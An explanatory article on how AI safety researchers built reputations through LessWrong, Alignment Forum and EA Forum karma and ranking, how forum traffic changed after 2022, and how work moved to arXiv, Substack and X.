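# How AI safety reputations moved from forums to X, Substack, arXiv and podcasts

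## How did LessWrong and the EA Forum turn votes into reputation?

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. For much of its history the field had few journals of its own, and until about 2022 people in it became known largely by writing on three linked web forums: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. Readers vote on what they read, and their votes largely determine what other readers see.

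Since then researchers and writers have also made their names elsewhere. X, formerly Twitter, is a social network of short public posts. Substack lets writers publish newsletters by email and on the web, free or for a subscription. arXiv is an online archive where researchers post preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. The forums remain active. The EA Forum shrank after 2022, but LessWrong had its busiest year in 2025.

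A writer may gain visibility, reputation or both from any of these places. Visibility is how many relevant people see a person's work, whatever they think of it. Reputation is what those people believe about the quality of the person's work and judgement. A forum vote changes visibility immediately, by an amount anyone can calculate. Its effect on reputation is indirect and depends on who reads the post and what they think of it.

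### Three forums for a small field

LessWrong is the oldest of the three. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early advocate of AI safety, began writing with others on a group blog called Overcoming Bias in 2006 and moved to LessWrong, a new site, in 2009. He posted essays almost daily for several years, starting on Overcoming Bias. These essays became known as the Sequences and were mostly about how to reason well. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, they attracted many people who cared about both rationality and AI, and the two communities have overlapped ever since. A nonprofit team, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the site on donations. Users may write about almost anything, so a technical alignment post can appear next to an essay on parenting.

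The AI Alignment Forum is narrower. In this field, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. The LessWrong team runs this forum too. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the team launched it on 29 October 2018 to replace an Agent Foundations Forum that dated from about 2015. The founders wanted a hub where the leading researchers could exchange ideas in public and new researchers could find their way in. Every post also appears on LessWrong, where it reaches a larger readership.

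The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many of them regard AI as one of the most pressing problems, but the forum's readers also include people who work on global health, animal welfare and grantmaking. According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry, the forum opened in 2014 with material from an earlier group blog, and a dedicated team relaunched it on new software in 2018. *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry* notes that this software, ForumMagnum, also powers LessWrong. The two sites therefore have nearly identical voting systems.

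Academic venues suited only some of what these people wrote. A researcher with experimental results on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, could submit them to a computer science conference. The abstract arguments about rational agents that occupied many early alignment researchers were much harder to publish. Journals also rarely let readers comment. On LessWrong, anyone could post an argument and get votes and replies within a day, sometimes from the people whose work it criticised.

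### Votes and karma

Users can vote every post and comment up or down. The LessWrong team asks them to treat an upvote as meaning "I want to see more of this". By that definition, an upvote doesn't grade truth or rigour, although many readers surely use it that way too.

One click casts an ordinary vote. Holding the button down, or double-tapping on a phone, casts a strong vote. The points that each vote adds or removes make up its vote weight, which rises with the voter's own karma. Karma is the running score that a post, comment or user accumulates from other users' votes. jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, and other contributors have published the weights for LessWrong, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page has the same ones:

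| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The scale is roughly logarithmic. From 100 karma upwards, a tenfold rise in karma adds three to five points to a strong vote. Ordinary votes barely differ between veterans and newcomers, so nearly all the inequality comes from strong votes. Few people have ever come near the top of the scale. Some years ago, a user listed the EA Forum's highest karma totals in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*. Only four people had passed 10,000, led by Aaron Gertler with 16,729. The heaviest vote anyone there could cast at that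 time was therefore worth 9 points, as much as nine newcomers voting together.

A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have posted, so a writer whose posts do well also gets a heavier vote on other people's posts. The designers intended this. In the discussion under *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a member of the LessWrong team explained that Reddit's karma, the model for LessWrong's system, rewards people for contributing, and that LessWrong was also giving contributors power. The EA Forum adopted weighted votes when it relaunched in late 2018. Before that, each vote was worth one point, and a commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* believed that nobody had re-weighted the old votes. If so, an old post with 13 karma may have pleased more people than a recent one with 30.

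Weighted voting is meant to protect the forum's standards when a post becomes popular elsewhere and strangers arrive to vote. If all votes were equal, the newcomers could outvote the regulars. The *LessWrong FAQ* similarly defends the system as a way to give more influence to users who have earned the community's respect and trust. But karma is a total, so it also rewards quantity. Someone with a hundred posts at 20 karma each has the same vote weight as someone with ten posts at 200 each. The system also depends on self-restraint, because nothing in the basic rules stops a user from casting strong votes on everything. A user with 100 karma who does so can easily affect the totals more than a restrained user with 10,000.

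Readers often want to mark an argument as well made but wrong, which they can't do with a single score. In January 2022, LessWrong began testing separate votes in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022). Users could rate each comment on several scales, all weighted by karma, but only the "overall" vote changed the commenter's own karma. By July, the site had settled on two votes for comments, the usual one and a separate one to agree or disagree. Commenters could then express an unpopular view without losing standing for it, as long as voters used the two votes as intended. Posts kept the single vote, so a reader who used it to show disagreement also moved the post down the page.

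### How karma moves a post up the frontpage

The frontpage is the forum's main list of posts, and most new posts find their readers there. LessWrong's developers borrowed its ranking formula from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, and give it in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{karma}}{(\text{age} + b)^{a}}$$

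Votes raise the top of the fraction and time raises the bottom. The constant *b* stops a minutes-old post from getting an enormous score merely for being new, and the exponent *a* sets how fast posts sink. The developers give no values for the two constants alongside the formula. For Hacker News, amix (2013), in *Hacker's news ranking algorithm*, recorded a *b* of 2 hours and an *a* of 1.8. (The working version on Hacker News was more complicated. According to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), it also dampened large vote totals and applied penalties to about a fifth of front-page stories.)

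We can use the Hacker News constants to calculate the effect of one vote. Suppose five posts compete for attention, and the newest has 5 karma after three hours. Its score is 5 / (3 + 2)^1.8, or 5 / 18.1, which is 0.276.

| Post | Age in hours | Karma | Score | Place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6 | 20 | 0.474 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 40 | 0.346 | 2 |
| C | 24 | 100 | 0.284 | 3 |
| New post | 3 | 5 | 0.276 | 4 |
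| D | 48 | 250 | 0.219 | 5 |

Now a user with 10,000 karma casts a strong upvote on the new post. That adds 9 points, which raises the score to 14 / 18.1, or 0.773, and moves the post to first place. An ordinary upvote from the same user would have added 2 points and moved it to second place, while a newcomer's vote would have added 1 point and moved it to third. A strong downvote from the 10,000-karma user would have left the post at −4, below everything with positive karma, where few readers would see it.

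Most of this power comes from timing. The same 9 points on post D, which is two days old and has 250 karma, would leave it in last place. If nobody else votes, the new post's score falls back to 0.276 before it is seven hours old. Until then, though, the post sits where most visitors look first, and some of them will vote.

The size of the jump depends on the constants. With an exponent of 1 instead of 1.8, older posts would hold their places for longer, and the veteran's strong vote would lift the new post only from fifth place to fourth. Two posts of the same age are ranked by karma alone, whatever the constants. In *Update on the home page algorithm*, the EA Forum's developers described testing a "slower" list on a third of users. The list was meant for people who visit less often, and it gave more weight to karma and less to recency. The developers have also conceded that which posts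 get past about 10 karma depends a lot on chance.

Both forums adjust their ranking formulas by topic. LessWrong lets users raise or lower whole topics in their own lists, and its developers set default boosts for posts on rationality and "world modeling" at a time when, as they put it, "AI content was going to eat everything". An AI safety post therefore needed somewhat more karma than an essay on reasoning to rank equally. On the EA Forum in 2022, following a topic gave its posts the equivalent of 25 extra karma in that reader's list, more than any single vote could add. The staff also marked down posts about the effective altruism community by default, reasoning that everyone can have an opinion about those posts and that they collect karma too easily.

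LessWrong's largest departure from the formula came in 2024, when its developers began testing personal recommendations. *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)* (2024) summarized the formula as "More karma means more visibility, older means less visibility." The developers liked this predictability but thought the formula tied the whole site to the past week's posts. For the test, a commercial service chose posts for each reader based on that reader's history of views and votes. The developers were pleased with the results, and *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* announced that people with accounts would now see a mixed list unless they chose otherwise. Half of the list came from the old formula and half from the recommender. The developers set the recommender to draw only a fifth of its choices from the previous 30 days, so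 a new post still depended mostly on karma for its first readers. Users could still choose between lists when they discussed the option in *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*.

### Gates that are not votes

LessWrong's moderators usually review new users' first posts and comments before these go live and anyone can vote on them. They reject some, and they keep a public page of the rejected posts, usually with a short reason for each.

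They also sort accepted posts into frontpage posts and "personal blogposts". A post qualifies for the frontpage if it is broadly relevant to the site's interests, is not tied to recent events, and tries to explain rather than persuade. Anything else becomes a personal blogpost, which most readers do not see unless they change a setting or visit the author's page. Announcements and community disputes are usually personal blogposts. The ranking formula hardly matters for personal blogposts because they are not in the default list.

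Low karma can restrict how often a user may post or comment. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, discussed using these rate limits as a moderation tool in an April 2023 post listed under *Site Meta*, and the software now imposes them automatically on people whom other users have heavily downvoted. High karma brings privileges. Users with 50 karma may moderate the comments under their own personal blogposts, and those with 2,000 may do so on the frontpage.

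Curation brings a post more readers. Each week the moderators pick about three frontpage posts that they consider especially well written or important, mark them with a star and email them to subscribers. A high vote count doesn't guarantee selection. In January 2025 the mailing list had over 30,000 addresses, and typically more than half of the recipients opened the email.

The Alignment Forum has the strictest rules on who can post. Only members may post or comment there directly, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to become one. The moderators invite people they trust who have a long record of contributions the moderators think are good. They have compared membership to a seat on a conference committee, since members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Everyone else can post on LessWrong and wait for a member to promote the post, or write to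 the moderators to ask for promotion.

A rule like this depends heavily on the moderators' knowledge of the field. In one case they decided a researcher did not meet the bar, although the researcher had published a safety paper at an AI conference and co-written a post the moderators admired. They added that they might have a blind spot about interpretability, the researcher's subject, because so much of that work appeared in academic venues they did not follow closely.

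### From being seen to being trusted

Visibility and reputation were most closely linked while everyone looked at the same list. LessWrong's developers worried about losing that shared list when they introduced recommendations. They wrote that a shared frontpage makes readers feel they have all read the same newspaper that day, and that it gathers discussion under a few posts. A writer whose post stayed near the top for a day could assume that many people in the field had at least read the title. Those people could assume the same of one another, so they could later mention the writer without explaining who it was.

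Established researchers might reply to a post in the comments or by private message, and the exchange could lead to a collaboration or an invitation. Membership of the Alignment Forum is the clearest example of a concrete benefit, because a record of good posts was the way in. When the moderators were unsure about a candidate, they asked other people in the field whether they had got value from that person's work. Karma had helped much earlier by bringing the work to those people's attention, but the moderators were now relying on the candidate's reputation among them.

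On LessWrong, anyone who holds the cursor over a username sees that user's karma, the date they joined and how much they have written. LessWrong's developers have found reasons not to treat karma as a measure of quality. Their recommender at first raised the share of readers who clicked on a post by 20 to 30%, but it did so by showing the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. The developers had hoped that votes would correct for this, but they did not, because users seemed to vote on those posts at least as much as on others.

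The EA Forum's Decade Review offers a rough measure of how well karma matches later judgement. Users voted on which older posts had proved most valuable, in some cases with years of hindsight. *Improving Karma* compares the top 150 posts from that vote with the 371 posts that had the most inflation-adjusted karma, and reports a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because every reviewed post outside the top 371 was given the same made-up rank of 1,000. The rankings are also not independent, since the forum's own users produced both, and this probably pushes them closer together. Even so, more than half of the review's top 150 posts were missing from the 371 with the most karma.

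## Have readers and writers left the forums since 2022?

The EA Forum lost about a third of its monthly users between late 2022 and late 2024, and that number has hardly changed since. Activity on LessWrong also fell after 2023 but recovered in 2025.

### The EA Forum since its peak

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Forum engagement doubled in the last year* defines a monthly user as someone who viewed at least one page that month while logged in. By this measure the forum grew quickly for years before it shrank:

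| Month | Monthly users |
|---|---:|
| October 2019 | 727 |
| October 2020 | 1,140 |
| October 2021 | 1,954 |
| November 2022 (peak) | 5,509 |
| November 2024 | 3,561 |

A forum user correctly calculated at the time that the drop in the last two rows is 35%, but the starting month makes the decline look worse than it was. In August 2022 William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, published *What We Owe the Future*, which brought in many new users. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and the forum was an obvious place to argue about what had gone wrong. A commenter on *CEA: still doing CEA things* pointed out in 2023 that September 2022 had over 50% more monthly users than March. The hours people spent on the site spiked with FTX's collapse, then fell back to roughly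 their April 2022 level. From October 2021 to November 2024, monthly users rose by 82%.

The user who calculated the 35% fall compared it with a 42% fall in applicants to EA Global, the main conference series of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), from 5,988 in 2022 to 3,460 in 2024. The user took the two falls as a sign that enthusiasm for effective altruism had dropped everywhere, regardless of what the forum's staff did. That may well be true, but the similar size of the falls is partly a coincidence, because the figures measure different things. The conference figure compares two whole years, while the forum figure compares two single months, the first of them the highest on record. Conferences also depend more on money. A member of the forum's staff believed that the events team had deliberately spent less once funding became scarce, a cut that would have had little effect on a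 website.

Forum use kept falling through most of 2024 and levelled off around October. *CEA is growing again* (Angelina Li, 2026) reports that 11,318 people logged in at least once in 2024 and 11,419 in 2025, a rise of 1%. The number who read at least 20 posts and also wrote a post or comment went from 1,809 to 1,798. These counts are annual, so they are much higher than the monthly counts in the table and can't extend it, but they show that the forum kept its readers and its most active participants in 2025. It didn't share in CEA's growth that year, when attendance at EA Global rose by 28% and the number of newsletter subscribers who clicked on a link rose by 18%.

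CEA cut the forum's staff after most of the decline had already happened. The forum had the equivalent of about five full-time staff before the cuts. This fell to about two and a half by spring 2025, including one engineer and three quarters of a full-time role on content, then to about two later that year and just over one and a half in 2026. Meanwhile, CEA's total staff grew from 42 to 66 during 2025, partly because it absorbed people from related organisations, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). CEA had chosen to put its effort into growing the movement through other programmes.

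At mid-2025 levels, the forum's staff cost about $550,000 to $600,000 a year. Users were spending about 240 hours a day on the site, an average of ten people at any moment, so each hour of reading or writing cost roughly $6 in staff.

CEA's online team listed preventing a further decline with far fewer people among its achievements of 2025. The numbers are consistent with this, but usage had levelled off before most of the cuts, only about two months after a new project lead changed the team's priorities. An equally likely explanation is that the people who had come for the book and the scandal had finished leaving. The project lead later said that technical work had done surprisingly little for engagement. Even the "slower" frontpage for infrequent visitors, which had seemed certain to work, barely helped.

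### LessWrong's fall and recovery

*(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post from late 2024, reported that activity on LessWrong had grown four- or fivefold since 2017 on almost every measure, but that many of those measures had peaked in 2023. Lightcone attributed the peak largely to the launch of ChatGPT and to two pieces by Yudkowsky: a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal and a 2023 article in *Time*. The surge was over by the end of 2024. Lightcone thought LessWrong had also lost some readers because of the collapse of FTX, but far fewer than the EA Forum had.

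In 2025, Google Analytics recorded almost twice as many LessWrong users as before, and around 65% more sessions and page views. Lightcone warned that these increases were probably about double the real ones, because AI agents now browse the web and Google Analytics counts them as people. With that correction, LessWrong had perhaps 50% more users and a third more sessions and views.

Lightcone's own totals suggest that even this may be too high. It reported 4.2 million users and 22 million page views for 2025. A year earlier, in a rough calculation of the site's value, it had put the annual figures at about 3 million users and 20 million views. By that comparison, users rose by 40% and views by only 10%. The earlier numbers were round and may have reflected the heavier traffic of 2023, so they don't refute the 65%, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

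Some of the new visitors came from chatbots. Lightcone estimated that chatbots sent hundreds to thousands of people to the site every day. Even a thousand a day would be 365,000 visits a year, less than a tenth of the users Google Analytics counted.

The figures for writers are even harder to interpret. Submissions to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, but much of the new material broke the site's rules on AI-written text, and moderators rejected a lot of it. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the number of authors tripled.

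Published posts are a better guide. LessWrong had 748 in November 2025, but that month was unusual because Lightcone was running Inkhaven, a residency at its Berkeley conference campus where 41 writers had to publish something every day. They wrote about 212 of the posts. These averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for everyone else's, and took 11 of the top 20 places for the month. In September, one regular reader had felt that the interesting discussion was mostly in quick takes, which are short, informal posts that the forums list separately. By the end of November, this reader thought it had moved back to full posts. The residency clearly made the site livelier, but that means LessWrong's best month for writing owed a lot to an event Lightcone organised.

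Outside estimates suggest that LessWrong's audience did not collapse in early 2026, but I would not read more into them than that. Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, ranked LessWrong 38,129th in the world in January (Similarweb, 2026) and 33,916th in April (Similarweb, 2026). A rank also depends on how other sites do, and the average visit shortened over the same months from 3 minutes 47 seconds to 3 minutes 20 seconds.

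Having more readers has not made LessWrong financially secure. Lightcone Infrastructure estimated in 2024 that advertising would bring in only about $40,000 a year, while the site cost over $1 million to run. In its next appeal, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), Lightcone said it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, the donation page showed $1,457,155, just above that minimum but well short of the $2 million goal.

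### "Super dead"

On 24 April 2026, forum user Noah Birnbaum wrote in *Noah Birnbaum's Quick takes*, a page of short posts, that "The EA Forum seems super dead". Readers, writers and a member of the forum's staff replied over the following days.

Michael Dickens objected that the forum had already had eight posts and two quick takes that day, and that a dead forum would have none. By comparison, LessWrong published about 25 posts a day in November 2025, or 18 without the Inkhaven writers. Jay Bailey thought Birnbaum was using "dead" as video game players do, for a game with fewer players than it used to have. Bailey disliked this usage because people don't want to invest time in something others call dead, so calling it dead can help make it so. Bailey suggested that "declining" would be more honest, if the forum was in fact declining.

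By then the forum was probably no longer shrinking. Vasco Grilo replied that engagement time had shown no clear trend for about two years. This doesn't quite match the staff's account of a steady fall through most of 2024, but he was describing hours and they were describing users, and the two accounts agree about 2025. James Herbert also understood that the forum had shrunk for a couple of years and then stabilised.

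Toby Tremlett, who worked on the forum's content, disagreed that it was "super dead" but had noticed that the average karma users gave to comments had fallen by more than the drop in user numbers could explain. Either people were voting less or they valued comments less. For someone trying to become known through good comments, this fall in karma matters more than the number of people who log in, because votes are the main sign that anyone has noticed.

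People have not stopped posting either. CEA's Giving Season event at the end of 2025 drew a record 113 posts, and 54 organisations took part in a week of posts about what they would do with more money. But the project lead had earlier worried that announcements from organisations discourage discussion. A forum can have many such posts and still offer little to readers who come for arguments.

### Why the EA Forum shrank

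The collapse of FTX fits the dates best, although it pushed the forum's numbers up before they came down. The decline began at the height of the scandal, and conference applications fell over the same two years. LessWrong, which has many of the same readers but is less closely tied to effective altruism, seems to have suffered less. Conflicting accounts of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation at the centre of the movement, complicate this explanation. Lightcone believed that 80,000 Hours had also been hit harder than LessWrong, but a member of the forum's staff understood that 80,000 Hours' traffic hadn't fallen at all. If the staff member was right, the damage was greatest among people already involved, who are the forum's main audience.

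Herbert offered a more specific version of this explanation. People usually spend a year or two around effective altruism before they post on the forum, so the shortage of recruits in 2023 and 2024 would only now be showing up there. He predicted that activity from accounts less than a year old had fallen more than activity overall, and that the forum would recover a year or two after CEA's other programmes. CEA could check the first prediction from its own records. The second fits 2025, when the other programmes grew and forum activity stayed flat.

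But the delay can't explain how the decline began. Usage was already falling in early 2023, before any missing recruits would have joined, and it levelled off in late 2024, when their absence should have started to reduce it. At most, slow recruitment explains why the forum hasn't recovered. A quieter forum could in turn reduce later recruitment. In the 2022 EA Survey, 36% of highly engaged respondents said the online EA community had been important in getting them involved.

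Birnbaum blamed crossposting (publishing the same text on more than one site). Much of what appears on the EA Forum also appears on LessWrong, along with a lot more about AI, so a reader has little reason to visit both. This is a weak explanation of the decline, though it plausibly describes one reader's habits. Tremlett pointed out that crossposting to LessWrong wasn't new. LessWrong's own activity was also falling between 2023 and 2024, which we would not expect if it had been taking the EA Forum's readers. Dylan Richardson thought the real problem was that too little good writing from Substack and organisations' own blogs was being copied to the forum. Tremlett agreed that more would help, and said that Substack writers almost always gave permission when the staff asked.

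Marcus Abramovitch argued that people used to come for the drama and stay for other things, and that the forum had made the drama less visible by putting posts about the effective altruism community, where most of the disputes take place, in a separate section. In the project lead's experience, drama was the strongest driver of engagement but also produced the worst comment sections, so moving it out of sight probably reduced the time people spent reading the forum. Mo Putera doubted that people who came for the drama and stayed for the rest made up much of the decline, and nobody in the exchange had data. Another user was glad of the change because the disputes had worsened their mood and their attitude to the movement, and the separate section may give readers like that a reason to stay.

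Private documents are harder to assess, since no one can count them. Birnbaum urged people to publish any document that didn't need to be private, and Grilo agreed. Some good arguments surely circulate only among colleagues, but this was at least as true before the forums grew. Lightcone says that in 2017 the field of AI alignment depended mainly on personal conversations with a few core researchers. Private writing could explain the decline only if it had increased since 2022, and neither Birnbaum nor Grilo offered evidence that it had.

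Erich Grunewald, who no longer read the forum much, guessed that the move to Substack mattered more than crossposting to LessWrong. Herbert thought conversation had dispersed to LessWrong, X and Substack. In 2025, CEA's staff said the forum risked losing strong writers to Substack if it became a much worse place to publish. Losing even a few would hurt the forum, because a small number of very active users write much of what others come to read.

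Competition from Substack and X can't fully explain the EA Forum's stagnation, because LessWrong's writers could move just as easily, yet LessWrong grew in 2025. One critic even argued that LessWrong was drawing writers away from blogs and from Substacks they might have started. The two forums differ most in their subject and their ties to effective altruism. Interest in AI rose sharply after 2022, while effective altruism went through the worst scandal in its history. I think those two facts explain most of the gap, and that Substack and X explain some of the EA Forum's failure to recover. Counting how many regular forum authors now publish mainly elsewhere would test this directly.

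### What the traffic figures leave out

None of these totals separates AI safety from other topics. AI is the biggest topic on LessWrong, but Lightcone's figures also include readers of posts about obesity, anti-ageing research and US shipping law. Li groups the EA Forum's users by how active they are, not by what they read about. The forum could have lost mostly readers interested in global health, or mostly people who now discuss AI on LessWrong, and the totals would look the same. To tell which happened, we would need counts of AI safety posts, and of their readers and comments, for each year since 2022.

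The totals also reveal little about who the readers are. CEA's monthly count leaves out anyone who reads without logging in, which could easily include a senior researcher following a link from a colleague. Google Analytics includes AI agents and people who glance at one page and never return. Most of LessWrong's users play no part in making anyone's reputation. In 2024, when the site was getting around 3 million users a year, Lightcone put the number who were active, in the sense that social media companies use, at between 3,000 and 30,000.

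The field has also grown, so a forum can gain readers while its share of the audience falls. *AI 2027*, a scenario published on its own website in April 2025, had about 5 million users that year, somewhat more than all of LessWrong.

Lightcone calls traffic only a "sign of life". It expects most of LessWrong's influence to come from a very small number of readers who make important decisions, and the same is probably true of reputations. A reader like David Bau, a well-known professor of interpretability, does more for the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist's standing in the field than thousands of casual visitors. Bau has introduced students to interpretability with nostalgebraist's LessWrong post on the "logit lens", a way of looking at a language model's predictions as they form inside it.

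Surveys come closer to measuring this kind of influence. In early 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed about 350 people, most of whom it had invited because it thought their work on global catastrophic risks was promising. When asked for their four most important influences, about 125 named 80,000 Hours, 45 named Yudkowsky's writing and 40 named the rest of LessWrong. That is a substantial share for a website, but the question was about what had helped people's careers and work rather than whose judgement they trusted. The survey was also too early to capture any later move to other sites.

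## Why do safety researchers publish on arXiv and on laboratory blogs?

Many machine-learning researchers have never visited LessWrong, and a university hiring committee is unlikely to know what its karma scores mean. Safety researchers who want those people to read their work usually put it on arXiv. Staff at AI companies can also publish on their employers' sites.

### The argument inside the forums

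In 2022 a LessWrong user argued that many posts there and on the Alignment Forum could easily go on arXiv too. Academic search engines would then list them, and people outside the alignment community might read them and build on them. Citations would also lead to more citations, because cited papers attract readers, some of whom cite them in turn. The user thought arXiv suited only posts that resembled research articles and had an audience beyond LessWrong, and didn't think most posts qualified. Submitting a post that already looked like a paper might take less than an hour.

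David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued on LessWrong in 2023 that funders should perhaps pay only researchers who produced work that outsiders could read and assess. He had been urging safety researchers outside universities to write their work up properly and submit it to machine-learning conferences. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reports in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that they told him they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Krueger added, in what he called a cynical aside, that not publishing protects a researcher from competition, because anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to that researcher first.

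Several forum users rejected the aside. Posts on the Alignment Forum are free and often easier to read than a PDF, so they hardly keep competitors out. One user worried instead that an academic might publish an idea someone else had posted on LessWrong and get the credit.

Steven Byrnes, who studies what neuroscience implies for AI safety, had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment after two years of full-time work on it. He was confident that more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time writing for journals. He read their papers closely and talked to them, and some told him he might be the first person other than referees and collaborators to read one of their papers in detail. He also thought that, for some projects, aiming at a machine-learning conference would at least halve the amount of useful research.

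David Manheim, who writes for both journals and the forums, answered that Byrnes was unusually good at approaching strangers. A young researcher without a PhD has trouble getting a hearing without some record that outsiders recognise. Manheim also thought researchers were wrong to consider only the benefit to themselves. Writing a paper takes its author time, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so an author can be right that a paper isn't worth their own time even though the field loses when it isn't written.

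Much of this disagreement depends on who could use the work. If everyone who could build on a piece of alignment theory already reads the Alignment Forum, publishing it as a paper adds little. Krueger was surely right that this condition was becoming less true as other machine-learning researchers took an interest in safety. A forum user who reviewed his post about two years later saw significant movement in the direction he wanted. But complaints continued. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, were frustrated by newcomers to interpretability who avoided academic venues and then "rediscovered" existing methods.

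### What it costs to turn a post into a paper

Forum writers who tried it found that an hour was optimistic:

| Forum writing | What its author did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A post on the varieties of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people aim at it | About 100 hours of extra writing, diagrams and polishing, shared among several people | On arXiv, with 57 citations when Manheim reported on it |
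| Issa Rice's post on why people work on agent foundations, the theory of what a rational agent is | Roughly 110 to 150 hours, shared with Manheim | On arXiv, with no recorded citations at that time |
| Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, a neural network's sudden change from memorising to generalising | Printed the web page to a PDF | Rejected as a "blog post" |
| The same analysis | Paid about $200 for a version in LaTeX, the standard typesetting system for scientific papers | Rejected without explanation |
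| Byrnes's series on brain-like AI | Hired someone to convert it to a PDF | Rejected without explanation, so he used another repository |

Rice logged 89 hours on the conversion alone. Manheim estimated that he had put in another 20 to 60 hours and was surprised that the total was closer to 150. Rice guessed that writing the original post had taken less than 20 hours, although most of the thinking had happened earlier. Manheim considered the extra text, figures and citations real improvements, but not the struggle with margins or the change to a more scholarly style.

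Nanda's case is the most instructive because almost nobody doubted the research. Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, reportedly thought well of its content. Other users blamed the formatting, and one had got a Word document accepted by making it look like a LaTeX paper. But the second rejection suggests that good typesetting isn't always enough. Nanda and several coauthors later wrote a full paper on grokking, which appeared on arXiv in January 2023.

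One commenter suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably shouldn't go on arXiv. Moderators had warned professors that they would probably reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate project. Rice and Manheim's paper took well under 300 hours, so the rule is too strict as a prediction, but it gives a fair idea of the effort moderators expect. People who write papers from the start have a much easier time. A mathematician in the same discussion had put 28 papers on arXiv without a delay, usually spending less than 15 minutes on a submission.

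### What a preprint gives its author

Google Scholar, a search engine for academic writing, indexes arXiv papers, counts their citations and lists them on a profile page for each author. A former research consultant, who summarised evidence for decision makers in industry and government, wrote on LessWrong that these summaries almost always left out anything not listed on Google Scholar or in a publication repository, even if it had 500 karma on the forum.

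A forum post gets most of its votes in its first few days, but a preprint can collect citations for years from anyone who writes papers. The Goodhart paper had 7 citations in its first year and 50 more after that.

Some academics are also reluctant to cite a forum. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that linking to LessWrong, unlike citing arXiv, can imply membership of what outsiders see as a slightly weird group. Krueger once wrote that some established academics placed LessWrong's users at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which beginners are most confident and know least. Few posts overcome this reluctance, although a good one can, as nostalgebraist's piece on the logit lens did.

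Publishing at a conference brings more prestige than posting on arXiv but takes longer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world." Most machine-learning researchers therefore post a preprint first, and many people have already seen the important papers on X by the time of the conference. arXiv's moderators check whether a submission is suitable but not whether it is correct, so researchers have a citable paper before any referee has read it.

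A preprint can also be a requirement for submitting to a journal. *The Alignment Journal*, the 2026 announcement of a new journal for alignment theory, says that every submission must already be on arXiv or one of four similar repositories, unless the repository doesn't accept that type of paper. Among the people behind the journal, it introduces Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, both long-standing alignment theorists, with links to their Google Scholar pages and to their LessWrong and Alignment Forum profiles. It gives only academic links for the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe and for Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind.

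### How many safety papers there are

There is no good yearly count of safety preprints on arXiv. The closest substitute is the number of papers that conferences accept, most of which also appear as preprints. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used an AI classifier to find them at leading machine-learning conferences:

| Year | Safety papers |
|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 9 |
| 2020 | 26 |
| 2021 | 31 |
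| 2022 | 48 |
| 2023 | 101 |
| 2024 | 370 |
| 2025 | 789 |
| 2026 | 954 |

(The 2025 figure is the study's total of 2,328 minus the counts for the other years.) The conferences grew quickly, but safety papers still rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 4.2% in 2024 and roughly 8% in 2026.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where researchers publish on safety and on racial harm, finds a higher total of 1,282 safety papers in 2025, up from 34 in 2020. It covers more venues, which accepted around 20,000 papers in 2025 alone. Both counts show a steep rise. In *Whose Safety?*, 97% of the safety papers were at mainstream venues, and only 63 were at the three conferences devoted to AI ethics.

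A looser definition gives a much larger count. ETO's *AI safety*, a page from a Georgetown University project that tracks research output, attributes 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 to authors in the United States. That was 21% of the world total, so the total was about 56,000. The conference study found 585 over the same six years. Most of the gap probably comes from ETO's much wider pool of journals and preprints, but the two definitions of "safety" almost certainly differ too. Any growth rate quoted for the field should therefore come with the definition used.

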